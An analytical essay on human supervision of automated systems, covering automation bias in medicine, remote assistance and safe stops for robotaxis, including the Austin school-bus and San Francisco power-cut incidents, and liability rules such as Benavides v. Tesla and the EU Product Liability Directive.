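In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. For each one, the researchers showed them a suggested rating and said it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

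Experience therefore gave only partial protection. The harm would probably be smaller in a clinic than in the experiment, because users would soon stop trusting a system that made so many errors, and a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer. AI support can also be beneficial overall despite automation bias. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening, with far fewer readings by radiologists.

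Bainbridge's argument about lost practice concerns what happens when the machine is absent. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the doctor's screen. The centres then did some colonoscopies with the software and some without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

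In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. Patients whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop bowel cancer later.

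It is less certain that the AI caused the fall. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may search less carefully. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it. Randomised trials usually find that AI raises detection, so the lower rate suggests that something else had changed, perhaps the patients or the workload.

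Three months also seems a short time for doctors this experienced to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark the screen, and searched less actively when it was off. That habit would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. A trial could give a much clearer answer by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then testing them all without it.

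### Better monitoring, more practice or less reliance on the supervisor

Supporters of driver assistance can reasonably reply that the failures in the Ford crashes came from design choices that engineers can change. The NTSB wants monitors to add up short glances away from the road and to distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. Under Euro NCAP's rule, the driver in San Antonio would have triggered an alert, since he looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. But he had already received alerts 29 and eight seconds before the crash, and looked back at the screen after each one. A lockout, or slowing the car after repeated alerts, might have helped him more than another alert.

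Training works best where an employer can require it. Parasuraman and colleagues found in a later experiment that people caught more automation failures after doing the task by hand for ten minutes. Airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and a hospital could schedule some colonoscopies without AI. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags, so screeners see threats more often and managers learn how many the screeners miss. Staging emergencies for drivers on a public road would be unsafe, and a car's owner has no employer to require practice.

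Professional status does not protect people either, as the Uber operator in Tempe and the testers who approved dangerous commands showed. The NTSB says in *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* that people who supervise test vehicles can become complacent too. It also found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the Ford crashes, which is a reason to doubt that explaining the limits again would have prevented them.

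Designers can instead let the driver steer along with the software, as some systems do. The software in these systems keeps the car less exactly in the centre of the lane. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that this keeps people more engaged, perhaps because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. But buyers may find such a car less impressive, and the method works only while drivers have their hands on the wheel.

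Another option is to add protection that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A new US standard for automatic emergency braking covers stationary vehicles at night and at motorway speeds, the conditions of both Ford crashes. In Priya's pharmacy, a separate program that caught half the errors she missed would cut the seven that reach patients to three or four. The program would have to make different mistakes from the main software, and the hospital would have to make sure she didn't check even less because of it.

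## Remote staff and safe stopping in driverless cars

A driverless taxi doesn't rely on a driver to notice warnings, but it still encounters situations that its software cannot resolve. The car can make a safe stop, ideally out of traffic, or request remote assistance, meaning advice from staff elsewhere. Some companies also let those staff drive the car remotely. If the car still can't continue, someone has to retrieve it in person.

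### From the car's question to its next move

In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey asked seven American companies how their remote staff work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to dispatchers who advise human drivers.

Suppose a removal van blocks a driverless car's lane, and the only way past is over the centre line. The car stops and sends a request with its camera images and perhaps a proposed path. Software passes the request to an available worker, who approves the path or suggests another. The car then checks the worker's answer against what its sensors detect at that moment, and goes only if the way is clear. In its letter to Markey, Waymo described a real case in which a car delayed following a worker's suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

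Waymo gives the typical one-way delay between a car and its remote staff as 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. This delay hardly matters when the car is standing still, because the worker needs several seconds to look and reply anyway, and the car's own check is meant to catch anything that changes in the meantime.

The same delay can be dangerous in remote driving. At 40 mph a car travels more than 5 metres in 300 milliseconds, so it has already moved that far by the time the worker sees the road, and her command to brake then takes more time to arrive. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. Tesla allows its staff to drive a robotaxi remotely only as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph, a speed at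 which the car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool that would let a worker prompt a stopped car to move from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles, but it has used the tool only in training. This seems only slightly different from very slow remote driving.

A remote worker also has a narrow view of the situation because she first sees the scene when the request arrives, much like a driver who looks up from a phone at a takeover request. It helps that the car is usually stationary or moving slowly. But Waymo measures its staff on handling time as well as correctness, so they have some reason to hurry. The question may narrow her attention further, so that if she is asked to choose a path round a van, she may not look for a fire hose behind it.

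### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, but there was no crash.

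Waymo had by then finished updating its cars in the school-bus recall, and this car did stop at first, but the worker's wrong answer led it to drive on. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the worker outdated information and whether the worker had a US driving licence. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. A delay of a fraction of a second makes little difference when the car is stationary, and the Waymo staff who hold foreign licences work in the Philippines. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its preliminary account doesn't describe what the worker could see.

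Markey's office also asked why the car followed unsafe advice, since all seven companies claim that their cars would reject it. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it detects the cyclist. In Austin, the road ahead may well have been clear, and the worker was wrong about the thing the car had requested help with, so the car had much less to check the answer against.

It could still have given the answer less weight. Suppose a car's software puts the chance that a bus has active signals at 90%, and workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is

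(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

That chance is far too high when children may be crossing. If a second worker independently gave the same answer, it would fall to about 0.4%. Waiting for a second answer would delay the car by a few seconds, and wrongly staying put would delay it by perhaps a minute. These numbers are invented, but a car that has stopped for a school bus should need strong evidence before it moves. When a worker makes a mistake, Waymo withdraws their certification until they have retrained. This may improve that worker's answers, but the car still depends on a single reply.

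Remote staff can also do things the car can't. NTSB investigators found that after a Waymo hit and slightly injured a child in Santa Monica, California, a remote worker in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Stops on fast roads, on railways and in front of fire engines

A safe stop is meant to bring the car to what standards call a "minimal risk condition", but the risk depends on where the car stops and what it does on the way there. For example, the Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman while pulling over.

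A driver approaching a stopped car on a freeway at 65 mph needs about 120 metres to stop, assuming two seconds to react and firm braking. Drivers who rely on automation may not react at all. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024 involved cars stopped in the road.

Some of the Baidu robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan in March 2026 were on roads of this kind. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the failure had apparently triggered the cars' safety stops. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a passenger named Lu who was stranded in the middle of the city's Third Ring Road while lorries sped past on both sides. Each time he called the help number on the car's screen, the system disconnected him. The cars stopped as a single faulty vehicle is supposed to, but they did so in moving traffic and all on the same evening. Gioino (2026) reports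 that Beijing suspended new permits a few weeks later.

Stopping on a railway crossing is worse, because a train can't steer round a car and may need more than a kilometre to stop. If a car can still move, it should clear the crossing before it stops, even if its software's assessment of the road beyond is uncertain.

A stopped car can also do harm by blocking emergency crews. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had already written about 50 reports that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) lists cars that blocked the way to an emergency or the entrance to a fire station, and others that drove into emergency scenes.

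### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark and mobile phone networks failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car could also ask remote staff for confirmation before it crossed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had added these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waited in the road for answers, and others got stuck behind them.

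Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). They made about one long stop for every four or five dark traffic signals they crossed, although ordinary congestion probably caused some of the stops. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that he kept sending messages for three hours.

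Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. People had to retrieve at least 63 manually, and firefighters or other emergency workers moved at least two of these, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). At least three Waymos hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

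Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told a state commission in January that the company's cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Even three obstructions would be serious if one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars seemed able to cross dark junctions, but the rule for when to send a request was also part of the system's design, and Waymo had not adjusted it to the size of its fleet.

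### Why the requests piled up

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, each sends one request an hour, and a worker takes 30 seconds to answer. The average number of busy workers is

1,000 × 1 × 30 / 3,600 = 8.3

The company employs 20 workers per shift, which seems ample until the power fails. Each car then needs an answer every five minutes, and answering promptly would keep 100 workers busy.

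Together, the 20 workers can answer 40 requests a minute, so if 1,000 cars take turns, each gets an answer only once every 25 minutes. In that time, a car spends four and a half minutes driving, half a minute with a worker and 20 minutes waiting. At any moment, about 800 cars are waiting for a worker.

This example assumes that a car can't move until a worker responds to its request. In normal service, Waymo's cars resolve most requests themselves before a worker replies, so the real queue would be shorter. The example also leaves out cars that block each other. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were stuck behind others. In that situation, staff who answered requests in the order they arrived would waste time on cars that were still blocked. They would need to see the whole street to know which car to free first.

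Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave about 600 cars waiting. Removing the need for cars to ask for help is more effective, and Waymo has tried to do this. At a city hearing in March, its director of product management said the company could now tell the whole fleet about a power cut, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

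These changes should work well in another power cut, as long as the message gets through when phone networks are failing. They would help less after an earthquake, when cars might send requests about rubble, fallen wires and people in the road. Waymo would need to recognise a surge in requests early and clear its cars from the streets before the queue grew. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic in San Francisco during the Fourth of July fireworks, half a year after the power cut.

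### What the companies disclose

The table combines the companies' letters to Markey with figures they later gave his office.

| Company | Where its remote staff work | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 (US staff), 250 (staff abroad) | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
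| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140, 500 at worst | No |

Most of the companies also explained what happens if the connection fails. For example, Aurora's lorries are designed to pull off the freeway, and Waymo's cars are designed to keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. The letters don't include test results that show how often this works.

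Markey's office objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, partly because of the longer communication delay. An extra tenth of a second matters little when the car is driving itself. A more reasonable concern is whether the workers know American traffic rules, such as those for school buses. Waymo says it trains them in local rules and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States.

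All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo did disclose that about 70 workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, which is too few for people to be secretly driving them. The figure doesn't prove that the cars handle the vast majority of situations on their own, although the website Human Progress treats it as proof. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 workers could answer 8,400 an hour. Waymo's cars drive a total of about 24,000 miles each hour, so the staff could in principle answer one request for about every three miles driven. The true rate may be far lower.

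Waymo says publishing the rate of requests would help its competitors. That may be true, but Waymo could give the figure to a regulator in confidence. Nobody outside the company can judge whether 70 workers are enough without knowing the rate and how much it rises in an emergency.

### California's new rules

There is no federal standard for remote assistance, though Markey has announced a bill. California adopted rules in April 2026 that require remote staff to hold a driving licence, which may be foreign, and to be trained for the tasks they do. The rules limit remote drivers of heavy lorries to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period, but set no such limit for remote drivers of cars.

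Other provisions respond to San Francisco's complaints. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic message closing an area to driverless cars, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message. This will clear cars that can move, but not a car stuck behind another robotaxi.

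Companies must also report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars stopped at once. The term covers a car that stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone fetches it or drives it, in person or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for advice and then drives on doesn't count, so most of the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco would probably not have appeared in these reports. The 30-second limit applies to calls from officials but not to requests from cars, so a company could meet it while hundreds of its cars waited in the road.

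## Who must report a failure and who pays for it

When an empty robotaxi blocks a fire engine, the company that runs it has no driver to blame. But most cars with automation still have a driver, and after a crash the driver and the manufacturer can each say the other should have prevented it. Whoever pays for a failure has the strongest reason to prevent the next one, so how courts and regulators settle these disputes affects safety as well as money.

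### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that people can absorb the blame when something goes wrong in an automated system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, this protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. It may happen accidentally or intentionally.

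In the Air France 447 crash, one of Elish's cases, it is easy to focus on the pilot who pulled the nose up and overlook the stall warning that stopped as the stall got worse. A person's mistake is usually recent and visible. A camera can show a driver looking at a phone, but not the meeting where engineers decided how long the software should wait before braking. If an investigation stops at the careless person, the obvious remedy is to punish or retrain them, which leaves the machine unchanged for the next operator.

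The argument contains two claims, that the operator takes most of the blame and that the operator had little control over what happened. Two American cases show that one can be true without the other.

### The prosecution of Uber's operator

An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 while its operator was looking down. Because of a potential conflict of interest, Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, asked Yavapai County to decide whether Uber was criminally liable. In March 2019, Yavapai prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019). The NTSB published its criticisms of Uber's risk assessment and supervision eight months later, in November.

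Prosecutors charged the operator in 2020 with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The county attorney said the operator "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle on our city streets", according to The Star's *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

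Elish's first claim fits this case well, because the operator was convicted of a crime while the company, which had removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's automatic brakes, was not charged. The second claim fits less well. She had no control over the software, but she did control where she looked, and watching the road was the main part of her job. It seems fair to hold her partly responsible, but harder to justify holding only her responsible.

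The prosecution probably had little effect on repairs. Uber settled with the victim's family within two weeks of the crash. It had also corrected the software and gone back to two operators per car before prosecutors charged the operator. Publicity and a federal investigation had already given Uber plenty of reason to act. A crash that attracts neither might well lead to the driver's punishment without any change to the car.

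### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2019, a Tesla driver in Key Largo reached for his phone while his foot was on the accelerator and crashed at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla, with a very different result.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Both tests use the technical knowledge available when the product was made.

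The plaintiffs said the car should have had three things that it lacked:

- a geographical limit that kept drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

The Chamber replies that none of these was customary in 2019, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It also argues that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and cause a collision behind it.

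That last argument is a good one, and Uber and Ford both made design choices for the same reason. The Chamber is less convincing about the other two features, a driver-facing camera and a restriction to mapped motorways, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise with both since 2017. Whether they would have saved anyone is less clear. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, the driver might have kept watching the road, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. He testified that he expected the car to help him, which supports the plaintiffs on this point.

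In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). It valued the losses at $129 million. Tesla's share is $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by the defence-side law firm WSHB, explains that the case for punitive damages rested on Tesla's marketing, which the plaintiffs said overstated what Autopilot could safely do.

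Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that Benavides was the first of these cases with a victim outside the car. This probably mattered to the jury, because someone standing beside a parked car has not had a driver's chance to read the warnings in the manual and has not accepted the risk.

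The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court. Tesla still argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 9 November 2026). The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety.

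The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of those damages would be about $128 million. The punitive award is almost five times Tesla's share, the ratio the Chamber cites, but only about one and a half times the full compensatory damages.

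So the driver did not absorb all the blame in this case, although he had more control than Elish assumes, since he was pressing the accelerator. The verdict also came too late to explain Tesla's main changes to driver monitoring. By August 2025 the company had been using cabin cameras for about four years, and it had recalled two million cars in 2023. If liability improves designs, it does so mostly because companies expect to pay damages and make changes long before a verdict.

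### Crash reporting in the United States

A lawsuit reveals the details of one crash, often years later. Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes so that it can learn of them within days. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 2025, covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash.

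| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Report within five days |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
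| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

A company that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 30-second rule stops a company from omitting a crash because the system switched off just before it. At 65 mph a car covers almost 900 metres in 30 seconds, so the rule also covers crashes that happen well after a takeover. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the 30 seconds allow for handoffs and mode confusion. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts, which makes sense because the driver may believe it worked.

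If Tesla's Full Self-Driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the fatal crash in Katy in June 2026, the order required Tesla to report the crash within five days, even though the driver had overridden the system. NHTSA could use the report to identify a crash that deserved a closer look, but not to conclude that the software caused it. Reports also cover crashes such as another driver rear-ending a robotaxi.

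Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. An outsider trying to judge what went wrong would want these items most. A software version may help a competitor, but a description of a crash on a public road usually seems unlikely to. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* makes much the same objection.

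It also criticises the rule that a company has to report only crashes it has heard about. Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the one in Philadelphia a month after it happened, when investigators contacted the company. Ford was collecting data from its cars, but not for this purpose. The NTSB has recommended that new cars with driver assistance automatically notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes.

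A manufacturer that collects better crash data can look more dangerous than one that collects less. Suppose two companies' cars each have 100 reportable crashes. One company receives crash data from its cars and reports 95. The other relies on owners' complaints and reports 30. The first appears to have about three times as many crashes, although the true numbers are equal.

The reports also omit mileage, so they can't be used to calculate crash rates. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,700 for driver assistance, although far more cars have driver assistance. The stricter criteria in the table account for part of this difference, and better recording probably accounts for more. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it was not designed for comparing technologies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*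 adds that companies must file reports before they have verified the facts.

Companies don't have to report near misses, such as a robotaxi passing a school bus with its stop arm out or driving between cones into a closed lane without hitting anything. NHTSA decided in May 2026 not to require such reports because of the extra work for companies. The agency can still learn of these failures from complaints and the press, but that works better for conspicuous robotaxis than for privately owned cars.

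### The new European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a company's servers. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business. The directive applies to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Under this rule, called strict liability, a company may have to pay even if it tested the product thoroughly.

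Companies can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after sale, but not if they controlled the product's updates and the defect came from an update or from the lack of one needed to keep the product safe. So a carmaker that knew about a network security flaw in its cars and didn't fix it could be liable for a resulting crash. The directive also covers destroyed data, unless the data is used professionally. An assistant's producer could therefore be liable under the directive if the assistant deleted someone's family photographs, but not if it deleted a company's database.

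A claimant who can't inspect a neural network will have difficulty proving that it is defective. A court can therefore order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets, once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Unlike the Benavides judgment, the directive does not reduce a company's liability to the victim when a third person, such as a careless driver, contributed to the harm. If a court had found Autopilot defective under these rules, the Key Largo victims could have claimed full compensation from Tesla, and Tesla could then have pursued the driver for his share. A driver hurt through his own carelessness can still receive less.

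Member states have to write all this into national law by 9 December. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't sue a company under the directive itself. Countries may also choose whether to let a company defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. This could matter a lot for machine learning.

### Britain and California

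Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the problem Elish described. The government can authorise a car as self-driving if it drives safely and legally without a person monitoring it. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. A company must take responsibility for each authorised car, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information about safety.

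The immunity doesn't cover matters such as insurance and seat belts, and it ends if the person fails to take over in the time the car allows after a takeover request. It doesn't protect people who use driver assistance, because their cars are not self-driving under the Act. It also wouldn't have protected Uber's operator, who was supervising an unfinished system. The government aims to bring the main provisions into force in the second half of 2027, so it is not yet clear how courts will apply them.

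Under a British law from 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to wait for the user and the manufacturer to resolve a dispute.

Before California's 2026 rules, the police had no driver to cite when an empty car broke a traffic law. Since July, an officer can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice itself carries no fine, but it creates a record of the failure even if nobody was hurt, which NHTSA's order doesn't do.

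The department can also now limit where, when and how many of a company's cars may drive, instead of having to choose between a warning and a full suspension. It suspended Cruise's whole driverless permit in 2023 but barred Waymo only from freeways in 2026. If a regulator can restrict cars only where they have failed, it is more likely to act early, and the company knows more clearly what it must fix.

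### Whether strict liability would save lives

The main argument for strict liability, which makes producers pay even when they weren't careless, is that they can do the most to reduce the risk. A manufacturer can see failures across its fleet and correct them with one update, whereas a driver can't read the code. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to find improvements that no regulator or jury would think to demand. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports a similar argument by an association of plaintiffs' lawyers.

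The Chamber argues, by contrast, that a company may leave out a safety feature if adding it could lead to losing hundreds of millions of dollars for not adding more. This concern has some merit, because a company that prevents a death gets no payment for it. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year on certain roads, an automated system would kill 40, and each death does $10 million of harm. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would owe $400 million a year. If human drivers and their insurers paid only $500,000 per death, because many people carry little insurance, they would owe $50 million for more than twice as many deaths, so the safer system would look far more expensive.

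But that result depends on letting human drivers pay too little. If they owed the full $10 million, their bill would be $1 billion, and they could pay for the manufacturer's system out of what it saved them. A government that wants strict liability without discouraging safer cars could start by making drivers carry more insurance. It could also limit punitive damages, which are much harder to predict than compensation. A Florida bill to restrict liability for makers of driver assistance would have been a step toward such limits, but it stalled in committee in March, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

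The Chamber's argument is also much weaker for some products than for others. The Chamber calls Autopilot a "safety-enhancing technology", but the evidence on driver assistance doesn't support that. Two of the three missing features in Benavides would have restricted how people used Autopilot, which is a convenience. Making a company pay for leaving those features out is unlikely to cause deaths.

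Robotaxis have a better safety record, and Waymo has expanded quickly even though it can't blame a driver. But its parent company is very rich, and a smaller firm might not survive one large verdict. Level 3 cars are the most worrying case, because a manufacturer can avoid much of its liability by selling a similar car as Level 2 and telling the driver to watch the road. Rules that assign liability to whoever is officially driving reward this choice, whereas the European directive lets the victim sue over a defect in either car.
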